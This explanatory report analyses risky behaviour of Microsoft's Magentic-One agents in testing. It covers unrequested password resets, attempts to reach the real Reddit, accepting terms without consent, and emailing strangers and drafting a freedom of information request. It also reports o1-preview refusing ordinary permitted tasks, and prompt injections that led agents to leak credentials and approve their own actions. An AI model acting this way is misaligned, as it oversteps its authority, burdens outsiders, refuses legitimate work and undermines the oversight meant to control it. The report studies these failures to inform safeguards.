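# Risky behaviors observed in Microsoft's Magentic-One agent system

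## How Magentic-One works and how Microsoft tested it

Magentic-One is an open-source team of AI agents from Microsoft Research. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code runner, to complete a task for a user. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) describe the system in a technical paper, *Magentic-One*, published alongside their announcement of 4 November 2024. They wanted one system that could look up a fact, read a spreadsheet, write a program and operate a website without being rebuilt between tasks. The paper also briefly describes risky steps the agents took during development and testing, including login attempts that continued until a website suspended the account. How the system chooses its next step and the environment it ran in affect how these incidents should be interpreted.

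### The five agents

The lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the work, gives instructions to four other agents and judges their progress. It does not use tools itself. Fourney and colleagues compare how it directs the browsing agent to telephone technical support, where the technician knows what to do but cannot touch the screen.

The browsing agent, WebSurfer, controls a Chromium browser. It turns each plain-language request into a single action: visit an address, run a search, scroll, click, type, or answer a question about the page. It then returns a screenshot and a written description. Because it can click and type, WebSurfer can fill in and submit forms, so it can log in to a site, post a comment or send a message wherever it has an account that allows this.

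FileSurfer opens local files, including PDFs, Office documents, images and audio, in a read-only preview program. Coder writes programs but does not run them. ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, executes the programs and shell commands it receives, including commands that can install new software.

Two of the five agents can change things outside their own conversation. WebSurfer can act on other people's websites, and ComputerTerminal can affect the machine it runs on and, if the network allows, anything a program can contact. Their reach was somewhat limited because WebSurfer could not hover over items or drag them, and the agents could not run code that needs an API key, the credential a program presents to an online service.

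### The control loop

The Orchestrator starts by filling in the task ledger, the first of its two written records, with facts that the user gave or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by code or reasoning, and educated guesses. The guesses let the model write down what it half remembers from training without treating it as settled, and the agents may use them when they get stuck or run out of time. The Orchestrator then considers the descriptions of its team members and writes a plan that assigns an agent to each step. The plan serves as a hint, and the software doesn't force any agent to follow it exactly.

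From there the system moves one step at a time. Before each step the Orchestrator answers five questions, and the answers make up the second record, the progress ledger:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

None of the five questions is about permission, so a step that goes beyond what the user asked for passes through the loop like any other, as long as it looks like progress.

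If the Orchestrator detects repetition or a lack of progress, it adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, the agents could continue while the counter was at two or below. Once it passed two, the Orchestrator stopped and wrote down what had gone wrong, what it had learned and what it might do differently. It then updated the task ledger, revised the plan and started again.

When the system makes a new plan, it also clears the agents' contexts (the running record of text that a language model has in view) and resets their states, but it keeps the task ledger. An agent that has just failed at something will presumably have no record of the failure unless the ledger or a new instruction includes it. The reset does not undo effects outside the system, such as a published post or a suspended account.

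The cycle continues until the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the run reaches a limit on attempts or time. If it has no firm answer by then, it returns its best guess. Microsoft has kept this design in its later Agent Framework, where developers can set the limits directly. An example in Microsoft's documentation allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets.

In their announcement, Fourney and colleagues illustrate the loop with an ordinary task that includes an image of a Python script. The agents must run the script on a given list of strings to get a web address, fetch the C++ program at that address, run it, and return the sum of the third and fifth integers. In the ledger's terms, the strings are a given fact, the C++ program is something to look up, and the sum is something to derive. FileSurfer reads the script from the image. Coder analyzes it, ComputerTerminal runs it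 to get the address, and WebSurfer opens the page and extracts the C++ code. Coder then analyzes that code and ComputerTerminal runs it. The Orchestrator judges the request satisfied and reports the sum.

If the address had led to a dead page, a few failed visits would have pushed the stall counter past its limit. Under a new plan, WebSurfer might then have looked for another copy, or Coder might have rechecked the script. Users usually want this kind of persistence.

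### The three benchmarks

Microsoft tested the system on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatically checked results. In two of them, agents use the live internet.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple, if tedious, for people and hard for AI systems. One asks for the enrollment count of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. Many questions require agents to use the open web, but only to read it. *GAIA* leaves out actions such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, because testing them without spamming real websites needed more thought.

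*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 tasks that take a person at least several minutes of browsing, with answers spread over 258 websites. A typical task is to find the supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago that sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. For the tasks that professionals contributed from their own fields, Yoran and colleagues filtered out websites that require a login. Both sets of tasks involve finding information, so an agent that emails somebody during one has added that step itself.

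In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of typical websites: an online shop and its administration panel, a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, a map and an English Wikipedia. The copies don't depend on the public internet. They run in Docker containers, which are sealed software packages that a tester can discard and restart from a clean image. The forum stands in for Reddit, runs on the open-source program Postmill and holds 127,390 posts. Many of the 812 tasks involve changing a site's content, such as publishing a post or deleting reviews. Some tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response to those is "N/A".

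Microsoft's set-up differed from the original in two ways that matter for the incidents. Zhou and colleagues logged every user in automatically with a stored cookie, whereas Fourney and colleagues gave the agents instructions for logging in and did not count that step as part of the task. Microsoft's developers also added a note to the prompt explaining that the forum was a Postmill forum filled with data from Reddit, because WebArena calls its forum Reddit and the agents kept objecting that they were on the wrong website.

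Zhou and colleagues stopped a test agent if it repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page or took three invalid actions in a row, because they thought the run would probably fail. When Magentic-One's loop detects repetition, it tries a new approach instead.

The reported experiments ran from August to October 2024. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model for text and images, ran every agent except ComputerTerminal. In a second configuration, o1-preview, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning, replaced GPT-4o in Coder and in the Orchestrator's planning. That configuration has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on WebArena's code-hosting site and 12% of those in its shop's administration panel. It refused, for example, a request to create a group with a few named members.

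| Benchmark | Where the agents act | Magentic-One, 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Live internet and supplied files | 38.0% (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 92% |
| AssistantBench | Live internet | 27.7%, with partial credit (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | No figure |
| WebArena | Self-hosted copies of websites | 32.8% (GPT-4o) | 78% |

Magentic-One's results on GAIA and AssistantBench were statistically comparable to the best at the time. On WebArena, Fourney and colleagues list two systems that did significantly better, WebPilot at 37.2% and Jace.AI at 57.1%. Newer agents have since scored far higher than Magentic-One on GAIA and WebArena. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% on GAIA for an agent running Claude Opus 4, though on the public validation questions rather than the hidden test questions Microsoft used. The company Steel.dev's leaderboard of web agents lists a GPT-5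 agent at 71.2% on WebArena in December 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are newer still.

### Precautions during the tests

The experiments ran in AutoGenBench, a testing tool that Microsoft (2024) had first presented that January. It starts every task in fresh Docker containers and keeps the logs outside them. This is partly to make comparisons fair, since an agent would look more efficient than it is if an earlier agent had already installed a Python library it needed. It is also meant to keep an agent that deletes files from spoiling every later test. The tool also lets testers repeat a task many times, because search results and model outputs vary from run to run.

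Fourney and colleagues also chose models with safety training and filters on both prompts and responses, restricted network traffic, and monitored the logs during and after each run.

A container protects the host machine, but it doesn't stop a browser inside it from submitting a form to a real website. WebArena's copies of websites prevent this as long as network rules keep the browser on them. GAIA and AssistantBench need the open internet, so safety in those tests depended much more on the models' training, the filters and the people watching the logs.

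Fourney and colleagues report in the announcement that, before the release, Microsoft also tried to make the system produce harmful content, bypass its safety training or obey instructions planted in web pages. They found no increased risk from the design. These tests covered misuse and attacks, not how the system behaves when an ordinary task goes wrong. The *Magentic One* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists no outside testers or auditors.

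Microsoft's *autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, the reference page for the released software, recommends several of these precautions to the public: containers, log monitoring, a human supervisor and restricted internet access. By default, however, human supervision is off, and code runs without approval unless the developer supplies an approval function. If Docker is missing, the code runs directly on the user's machine.

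### What the scores counted

GAIA and AssistantBench compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. In WebArena, a script checks the answer or inspects the website, for example to see whether a requested post exists. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not assess how an agent reaches its answer. They explain that many paths can be correct and that they knew of no simple way to grade them. Fourney and colleagues also list accuracy-only scoring as a limitation, but the omissions they name are cost, delay, and what users prefer and value.

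An improper step therefore did not lower an agent's score. An agent that reached the right answer by bothering a stranger would have scored the same as one that looked it up. In WebArena, an extra action would have lowered the score only if it spoiled what the script checks.

Scoring of this kind can also penalize caution. Zhou and colleagues at first told their GPT-4 agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When they removed the instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but its success rate on the impossible tasks fell from 77.78% to 44.44%. A developer who wants a higher overall success rate therefore has some reason to discourage the agent from giving up.

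Magentic-One ran on ready-made models and discarded whatever it had worked out once a task ended, so being scored on benchmarks could not have taught it to misbehave. However, its score of 38% on GAIA doesn't show how many runs, successful or failed, included a step that nobody had authorized. The only way to find out was to read the logs.

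## What the agents did and what stopped them

Fourney and colleagues describe the incidents in one paragraph of the paper's discussion of risks. The agents kept trying to log in to a site until it suspended the account, left a copied forum for the real Reddit, accepted cookie notices and terms on their own, and tried to get help from people outside the tests. Most of this is overreach, a term the paper doesn't use, in which an agent takes an unauthorized step to complete its task. Fourney and colleagues write that the agents attempted steps "that would otherwise be risky", meaning risky without the containers, copied websites, filters and monitoring around the tests.

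### The failed logins

During development, a setup error prevented the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's copied websites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset its password.

The agents were supposed to log in, so their first few attempts were ordinary work. They went further when they tried to reset the account's password, which nobody had asked them to do. On a real service, a successful reset could have locked out the account's owner or anyone who shared the login. This account belonged to a test site that the developers could wipe and restart, so a reset would probably only have spoiled the test.

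The account suspension stopped the login attempts, but Fourney and colleagues don't explain what stopped the password reset. Many sites email a reset link, which an agent couldn't use without access to the inbox, but it is only a guess that this happened here. They also don't say which site it was, how many attempts the agents made, or whether this happened in more than one run. The mistake may have surfaced while the developers were debugging their WebArena set-up, which they did on 422 of the benchmark's 812 tasks.

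The paper also doesn't describe the mistake itself. If the developers supplied a wrong password, the agents would have seen the same error message as someone who had forgotten theirs, and many people would then try resetting it. If the login page was broken, a reset would have made less sense.

### From the copied forum to Reddit

In some runs, the agents noticed that WebArena's Postmill forum wasn't Reddit and tried to start working on the real site. Network restrictions the developers had already put in place blocked them.

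It is debatable whether this was overreach, since an agent that has instructions about Reddit and finds itself on another site has some reason to go to Reddit. The danger was that it could have posted test content where real people would see it, because WebArena's forum tasks include publishing posts. It would have needed a working Reddit account to do much more than read, and Fourney and colleagues don't mention one.

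Fourney and colleagues don't report how often agents headed for Reddit before the developers added the note about Postmill to the prompt, or whether any did so afterwards.

WebSurfer only occasionally recognized that the forum was an imitation of Reddit. Otherwise it apparently took the forum for the real site, which adds to the researchers' concern that a fake website could fool an agent. When it did recognize the imitation, it sometimes tried to leave the test environment.

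### Cookie notices, terms and captchas

The agents also "quickly accepted cookie agreements and website terms and conditions" without involving a person. They refused to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. Fourney and colleagues call those refusals correct but don't say whether they came from the models' training, an instruction or a filter.

Nothing seems to have stopped the agents from accepting cookie notices and terms and conditions. People routinely dismiss cookie notices, and an agent that asked about each one would be tiresome to use. Terms and conditions deserve more care because they can commit users to something they have never read. Fourney and colleagues report the two together and don't identify the websites or the terms, so it is hard to judge how much was at stake.

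### Attempts to get people to help

Fourney and colleagues describe the last group of incidents as more worrying. In a handful of cases, the agents tried to recruit people by posting to social media or emailing textbook authors. In one case they drafted a freedom of information request, which asks a public body to release records it holds.

Fourney and colleagues don't say what prompted the agents to look for help, which tasks they were working on, or how long they had searched first. Many of the test questions ask for obscure facts, and a textbook author or a government office might well have an answer that the agents couldn't find online. That would fit the agents' choice of whom to ask.

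The Magentic-One paper says the attempts failed "in each of these cases" because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, "and/or were stopped by human observers". "These cases" most naturally refers to the attempts to recruit people. It can't refer to everything in the paper's paragraph, because the agents did accept the cookie notices.

The "and/or" leaves unclear which barrier worked in which case, which is probably the most important gap in the account for anyone who wants to use such a system. An agent without an email account can't email a textbook author, however badly it judges the situation. Once a user connects a mailbox, only the model's own restraint or a person who is watching can prevent the message.

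Fourney and colleagues don't explain why these attempts worried them more, but their later discussion suggests a reason. They list sending emails and filing forms among the actions that are probably hard to undo. Such actions also affect people outside the test. A textbook author might spend time replying, and a government office might have to process the request, whereas a suspended account on a copied website inconveniences only the developers.

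The agents had also moved further from their instructions than in the other incidents. In those, they were meant to log in, the WebArena tasks mentioned Reddit, and websites often show a cookie notice before a visitor can use the page. But the system itself came up with the idea of writing to a stranger. A human researcher who wrote to a textbook author might be praised for initiative, and Fourney and colleagues don't report that the agents lied or posed as people. But a researcher would usually know whether their employer minded, and could be held responsible for the letter.

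The attempts continued "until prompted otherwise". This most likely means that the developers added an instruction against recruiting people and the agents then stopped, which would be weak evidence that a written instruction can prevent the behavior in later runs. It could also mean that someone intervened during a run and told the agents to do something else, which would show only that the agents obeyed a correction. Fourney and colleagues don't give the wording of the prompt, the number of runs that followed it or any comparison with runs that lacked it.

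### How the story changed in retelling

Microsoft's announcement and the press coverage shorten the paper's account and leave out some details that affect its meaning. In the announcement, Fourney and colleagues mention the failed logins and the attempts to recruit people but omit Reddit, the cookie notices and the captchas. They also replace "until prompted otherwise" with "until explicitly stopped", which sounds more like a person stepping in than a change to a prompt. Microsoft last modified the page in July 2025, so its wording may differ slightly from what reporters saw in November 2024.

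The technology news site The Decoder covered the release in *Microsoft tests AI agents that can order shawarma*, and the developer news site InfoQ covered it in *Microsoft Introduces Magentic-One, a Generalist Multi-Agent System* (2024).

| Detail | Fourney and colleagues, paper | Fourney and colleagues, announcement | The Decoder | InfoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | One website, one account, temporary suspension, attempted reset | Same | "Websites" and "accounts", attempted resets | "Repeated login failures" |
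| Cause of the failed logins | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Move to the real Reddit | Blocked by network restrictions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Freedom of information request | Drafted, in one case | Drafted | Agents tried to "file" requests | Not mentioned |
| Why attempts to reach people failed | No tools or accounts, human observers, or both | No tools or accounts, or human observers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

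The Decoder refers to several accounts on several websites, but the paper describes only one test account. The Decoder doesn't mention that the websites were copies or that a set-up mistake had made the login impossible. It also reports an attempt to file requests, whereas the paper describes only one drafted request, which may well have been a step toward filing. It omits that the attempts to reach people failed. A reader could easily conclude that the agents had locked real users out of their accounts and written to government offices.

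InfoQ's account is closer to the original but misleading in a different way. It lists Microsoft's red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, among the measures against risks such as the failed logins and the attempts to recruit people. But the red-teaming covered misuse and attacks, not ordinary tasks that go wrong.

### What the case report can support

The paragraph in the paper is a case report by the people who ran the system, and it is good evidence that the incidents happened. Fourney and colleagues had the logs and little reason to invent behavior that makes their own system look worse. One well-observed case is enough to show that agents built on ordinary commercial models can try to contact a stranger during a test, apparently without a user or an attacker asking them to.

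The Magentic-One paper doesn't give a rate for the agents' attempts to recruit people. The three benchmarks contain about 1,490 tasks in total. If "a handful" means five, and if the developers had run each task once and read every log, the agents would have made such an attempt in about one run in 300. But the developers ran many tasks more than once, which would lower the figure. They also describe reading logs by hand as laborious, so they may have missed some attempts, which would raise it. The rate could be many times higher on tasks where the agents couldn't find an answer online, if that was mainly when they looked for outside help.

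The model behind each incident is also unknown. GPT-4o ran most of the agents in the reported experiments, but development had started earlier. In a June talk, *AutoGen Update*, Fourney (2024) described a team of four agents that had reached the top of the GAIA leaderboard in March. This team already had a ledger and made a new plan after three stalled rounds. The version of GPT-4o in the later experiments dates from 13 May 2024, so the March team must have used something else. Fourney and colleagues place the failed logins "during development" and give no dates for any of the incidents, so it would be a mistake to cite them as findings about GPT-4o.

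Without transcripts, it is also unclear how far each attempt went. The Orchestrator may have put an email into its plan, or told WebSurfer to send one, or WebSurfer may have opened a contact form and typed a message. Each of these could count as an attempt to email an author, but some are closer to causing harm than others. Microsoft's verbs, such as "recognized" and "recruit," also suggest intentions that the published account can't establish. They are best read as shorthand for computation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, explains that it uses words like "pursue" and "choose" in this way, without attributing humanlike intentions to the systems.

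Fourney and colleagues offer most of the incidents as examples, so there may have been others.

The evidence for these incidents is informal. The developers noticed them while building and testing Magentic-One for other purposes, and they don't describe a test designed to measure overreach. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which drew on public information and correspondence with developers, found that developers generally disclose plenty about what their agents can do and little about safety. Its entry for Magentic-One describes the safety material in Microsoft's paper as "ad-hoc evaluations of failures and safety concerns". "Ad-hoc" seems fair, although the entry dates the launch to November 2023, a year too early.

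Microsoft's statement that its red-teaming found "no increased risk from our design" is compatible with that description. The statement is a comparison, but Microsoft doesn't say what it compared the design with or how many tests it ran. Agents could pass every test of misuse and attack and still email a textbook author, because the email might be polite and harmless in content, and no user or attacker might have asked for it.

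### What Microsoft recommended

Fourney and colleagues conclude that agents must operate under "a strict principle of least privilege, and maximum oversight". Least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, means giving a program only the access its task requires. The network restrictions that kept the agents off Reddit are an example. The agents' lack of email and social media accounts had the same effect, whether or not the developers intended this.

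The rule is harder to follow outside a laboratory, because a general-purpose assistant is useful for its many abilities, and each requires some access. For instance, an agent that books travel needs an account and a means of payment, and could misuse both.

Oversight takes effort, but Fourney and colleagues think it might partly make up for that by saving time and money. Magentic-One could take tens of minutes and several dollars to work on a task, and a person who helped when the agents got stuck might save some of the steps. In a December 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*, Ece Kamar, a co-author of the paper who directs the lab, called human control "paramount" until agents perform almost perfectly. She said the best systems of the time completed 30% to 35% of the tasks the lab gave them, compared with about 85% for a person. The interview doesn't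 cover the incidents. The lab's *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) later presented a system designed to keep a person in the loop.

Fourney and colleagues also want agents to distinguish between actions that are easy to reverse, those that take some effort to reverse, and those that are permanent. The system should pause and ask a person before doing anything that is hard or impossible to reverse. Under this rule, an agent would have had to ask before emailing a textbook author or filing a freedom of information request, but not before drafting the request, since anyone can delete a draft.

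A system that judged each action separately could have approved every failed login attempt, because a single attempt is harmless and leaves nothing to undo. The account was suspended because the attempts accumulated. Such a system might also treat accepting a website's terms as a routine click.

Fourney and colleagues foresaw further risks, most of which involve deception. Agents on the public internet will encounter the same phishing and misinformation that people do, and an agent that holds a user's personal data could give it away. Attackers who expect agents to visit a page can plant instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers propose more human oversight, tools that check web addresses for misspelled imitations and verify a site's security certificate, and training that includes examples of phishing for the model to reject.

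In an attack called crescendo, a person starts with an innocent request and gradually escalates until the model agrees to something it would have refused at the outset. Fourney and colleagues suggest that a similar escalation could occur as agents in a team talk to one another, either by accident or because one of them is malicious. They consider filters on prompts and responses a reasonable short-term defense, and they call for safety training that covers long exchanges as well as single requests. They also mention the social risk that agents could deskill or replace workers.

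Microsoft warns users on the software's reference page that the agents sometimes try risky things, such as "recruiting humans for help" and agreeing to cookie notices without human approval. So Microsoft did not treat the problem as solved, whatever prompt ended the attempts during testing. It also warns that web pages might mislead the agents through prompt injection, despite the reassuring red-teaming result, and advises users not to share sensitive information with the agents.

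The page documents two ways to involve a person, and neither clearly provides the pause that the paper recommends. One is an approval function for running code, which would not apply when WebSurfer submits a form or sends a message through a website. The other is adding a human participant to the team, which gives the Orchestrator somebody legitimate to ask for help. However, Microsoft's description doesn't indicate that the agents must consult this person before they contact anyone else.

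## What logs and experiments show about causes and safeguards

Fourney and colleagues give no transcripts of the incidents, so any explanation has to be based on how Magentic-One usually behaves. Their paper provides evidence of this from an automated analysis of the system's logs and from experiments in which they removed parts of the system.

### What the log analysis found

To find recurring mistakes without reading every log, Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each one into a postmortem that tried to identify the root cause of a failure and any contributing factors. GPT-4o then wrote a few short labels of its own for each postmortem. These labels varied widely, so GPT-4o merged similar ones over several rounds, using a random sample of 200 logs. The researchers applied the resulting ten labels to all the logs from the validation tasks, which they had used for development.

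The most common label, "persistent-inefficient-actions", appeared in all three benchmarks. It covers agents that kept doing something that didn't work. For example, WebSurfer repeated failing searches without changing the query, and the Orchestrator kept telling agents to follow the same flawed approach. This is a little surprising because the system checks for repetition before every step. Either the Orchestrator often missed the repetition, or its new plans were too similar to the old ones.

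Two rarer labels describe behavior closer to the failed logins. Under "neglected-error-notifications", agents ignored warnings and resubmitted the same form unchanged after input errors. The label "access-and-security-barriers" covers trouble with authentication and restricted areas, but it mixes the agents' conduct with weaknesses in the websites. In one of its examples, the stated problem is poor password policies that allow repeated login attempts, whereas someone looking for overreach would ask why the agents kept trying. The example resembles the login incident, except that the site in that incident did suspend the account.

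None of the ten labels covers unauthorized steps. Such steps may have been too rare to get a label, or GPT-4o may not have classified them as errors.

The examples in the paper are summaries, apparently written by GPT-4o, not extracts from the logs. Some are hard to match to any of the benchmarks. One describes a data migration and another describes revising manuscript drafts, and neither sounds like a GAIA question, an AssistantBench search or a WebArena task. GPT-4o may have garbled these examples or made them up.

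### How far to trust the labels

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models diagnose failures of this kind. The study used 58 failed Magentic-One runs, 30 on GAIA questions and 28 on AssistantBench tasks, along with 126 failed runs by automatically assembled agent teams. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent most responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labeling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

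GPT-4o did poorly at finding the causes of failure in the Magentic-One logs. Its best method named the right agent about 55% of the time. No single method found the step where the decisive error occurred in more than 9% of runs, though combining two methods raised that to 12%. On the longest logs, of about 130 steps, it almost never found the step. It was more reliable in the aggregate, where all three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent that most often made the decisive error. Microsoft's ranking of common problems therefore deserves more trust than GPT-4o's account of any one run. Other models have the same weakness. In a comparison in *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for teams of agents, model judges disagreed about why runs had failed, although they all had the same information.

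Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs, and they counted a mistake as decisive only if correcting it would have made the task succeed. They were not looking for unauthorized actions, and their dataset omits any that occurred in successful runs.

MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, also lacks an entry for overreach. It was compiled by researchers at UC Berkeley, who also examined Magentic-One's failures on GAIA. *LumiMAS* (2025) summarizes the list as covering problems with specifications, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification or termination. The nearest entries to overreach are disobeying an assigned role and failing to ask for clarification. An agent could avoid both and still email a textbook author, if its role was to find information and the question was clear. *Maat* (2026) describes an automatic check that agents stay within their declared roles,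 but there is little public evidence so far of how well it works.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also used MAST to study how much repetition matters. Agents running Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in well over half of their successful runs and well over half of their failed ones. A rule that stopped an agent whenever it repeated a step would therefore end many runs that would have succeeded.

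### What happened when parts were missing

Fourney and colleagues tested the GPT-4o version of Magentic-One on GAIA's validation questions with different parts removed, a method called ablation. When they replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next, performance fell by 31%. They attribute this to the loss of the ledgers, but the simpler version also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the other agents, so the experiment can't show how much each loss contributed. Removing individual agents lowered performance by between 21%, for Coder and ComputerTerminal, and 39%, for FileSurfer. These percentages are presumably relative, since the full GPT-4o version solved only about a third of GAIA's test questions.

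The ablations counted only correct answers, so they don't show whether the simpler Orchestrator would also have taken fewer risky steps.

The logs from these experiments show that the agents found a way around a missing tool in several cases. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, they had FileSurfer read a program's code and work out what it would print, which solved a task that seemed to require running the program. Without FileSurfer, they tried to find an online viewer for a PDF.

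Fourney and colleagues call these workarounds creative. The first is harmless, but whether the second is depends on the file. If the PDF was already on the web, a viewer would only have displayed it, but if it was a private document on the user's machine, the agents would have had to upload it to a company the user had never heard of. The same ability to find another way to finish a task could lead the agents to write to a textbook author when a search fails.

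The models were sometimes cautious, but not reliably where caution was needed. One of the WebArena tasks that o1-preview refused was to create a group with a few named members, even though the user had asked for this and the website was a copy. The paper doesn't give the model's reasons, but adding named people to a group may have looked like misuse of personal information. Other agents in the same project accepted terms and conditions that no user had seen.

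### Two explanations

One explanation for the incidents is that a faulty set-up made a step impossible, and the agents kept trying because they ran in a loop designed to retry. On this view, their behavior was more a malfunction than overeagerness, and the remedy is to fix the set-up and limit the retries.

The other explanation is that the agents pursued the goal resourcefully without checking what they were allowed to do. When one approach was blocked, they looked for another, such as resetting a password or emailing an expert. Better set-up would help less with this problem, because agents are often blocked during ordinary tasks.

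The log analysis mostly supports the first explanation. Stubborn repetition was the most common problem, and another common label, "underutilized-resource-options", covers agents that overlooked tools they already had. On the whole, these agents were not very inventive. The workarounds in the ablations support the second explanation, but Fourney and colleagues report only several of them, and only a handful of attempts to recruit people. Inventive behavior may still have caused the worst incidents, even if it was rare.

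### The failed logins, step by step

The following account reconstructs how the login episode could have unfolded, based on the published design of the control loop rather than a record of the episode.

If the developers' instructions contained a password that didn't work, the Orchestrator would record it in the task ledger as a given fact and write a plan that began with logging in. WebSurfer performs one action per request, so a single login attempt would take separate rounds to type the username, type the password and click the button. Most of these rounds would look like progress, and only the last would produce an error.

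If the Orchestrator counted each failed login as one stall, it would make a new plan after the third. It would also clear the agents' contexts, so WebSurfer would lose its record of the failed logins while the website kept counting them. Unless the Orchestrator had flagged the password as possibly wrong, the new plan would reasonably begin with logging in again. A site that suspends accounts after five failed logins would suspend this one during the second plan.

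The suspension would make another login attempt useless, so the loop would call for a different approach. Many login pages have a link for forgotten passwords. Following it would be a new step and would look like progress, so it would pass both of the checks meant to keep the agents on track. None of the loop's five questions is about whether a step is permitted, so nothing in the loop would make the Orchestrator consider whose account this was.

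On this account the mechanical explanation covers the episode as far as the suspension. It doesn't cover the reset, which was a new idea.

The other incidents are harder to sort by cause. The mislabeled forum was also a set-up problem, but the agents that tried to leave it for the real Reddit weren't retrying anything. Agents also accepted cookie notices and terms without treating consent as the user's decision. Neither explanation fits this behavior well, because nothing had failed and clicking "accept" takes no resourcefulness.

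The attempts to recruit people fit the second explanation best. Fourney and colleagues mention no faulty set-up in those cases, and a retry mechanism alone would not produce a freedom of information request. The loop may still have contributed, since after repeated stalls it prompts the Orchestrator to consider what to do differently, and asking someone who knows is a good option.

The agents showed some sense of limits by refusing to solve captchas. Unlike a contact form on a professor's page, a captcha is a familiar sign that a website's owner wants to keep software out, and the models' training may well have covered captchas.

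If the original logs show that the emails and posts came mostly just after a change of plan, the loop probably helped cause them. A more direct test would be to deliberately break the login on a copy of a website and run the system many times, with and without a sixth question, one about permission.

### Magentic-UI's approvals and isolated browser

Microsoft's later system, Magentic-UI, adapts Magentic-One's team of agents and has a person make several decisions that Magentic-One left to a model. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the agents start. If the Orchestrator later revises the plan, the user must approve the new version too.

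Individual actions then pass through what Mozannar and colleagues call an action guard. The developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or place an order, so the system uses a separate language model to check whether a proposed click needs approval. Users can also require approval for every action.

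The agents' browser runs in a container, separate from the user's browser and without saved passwords or logged-in accounts. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can also list the websites the agents may visit, and the agents must get approval before visiting any others.

Mozannar and colleagues were concerned with overreach as well as attacks. They cite Magentic-One's freedom of information request as an example of how agents can depart from what people want even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Their safeguards would probably have caught some of the 2024 incidents. The agents would have had to ask before visiting Reddit if they had been given a suitable list of allowed websites, and they couldn't have emailed anyone from the user's account without a logged-in mailbox.

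It is less certain that the safeguards would have caught the password reset. If the Orchestrator had put it in a new plan, the user would have seen it. But WebSurfer can now take several actions per request, and Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more within a step than its description called for. A reset could therefore happen inside a step called "log in", and detecting it would depend on the model that reviews clicks. The same is true of a message sent through a contact form, which needs no account.

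Magentic-UI also makes the user a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can ask them for help after the other agents have tried and failed, which gives it less reason to contact strangers. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 GAIA questions with a user simulated by GPT-4o, which had a human-written plan for solving each task. The success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from the 18% of tasks in which the system gave no answer and the simulated user answered instead, and a real user often won't know how to solve the problem.

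A study with 12 participants showed that people are an imperfect safeguard. Several thought they didn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though two preferred too many approval requests to too few. One participant noticed that the agent was collecting aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. Another said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose of having one.

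### The adversarial tests

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 adversarial scenarios. Some asked the system directly to do something dangerous, some used tricks that also work on people, such as a fake browser update, and some hid instructions for the agents in web pages. With the default protections on, none of the attacks succeeded. The system refused, asked the user, or was blocked by its container.

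The researchers then switched the protections off in an experimental version running GPT-4o. The tricks aimed at people still failed, but planted instructions worked once the researchers varied the wording. The agents revealed private credentials, searched a user's email for security codes, and logged in to Magentic-UI's own interface to approve their own actions. An approval step therefore protects users only to the extent that the agents are kept from using the approve button.

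This is good evidence that the protections help against those attacks and that GPT-4o's own caution wasn't enough. It is much weaker evidence about overreach, because the scenarios, like those in Microsoft's earlier red-teaming, tested misuse and attacks. Isolation should help in both situations, since an agent can't use credentials its browser doesn't have. The reviewing model is less certain to help with overreach, because it has to recognize that a polite, well-meant message needs permission.

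### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Magentic-UI places limits around a model, but in September 2026 Microsoft also proposed changing how its models themselves behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported on a 37-page draft code from the Microsoft AI division, meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

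The draft aims to keep the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, under meaningful human control. It is for Microsoft's own models, whereas Magentic-One ran on OpenAI's.

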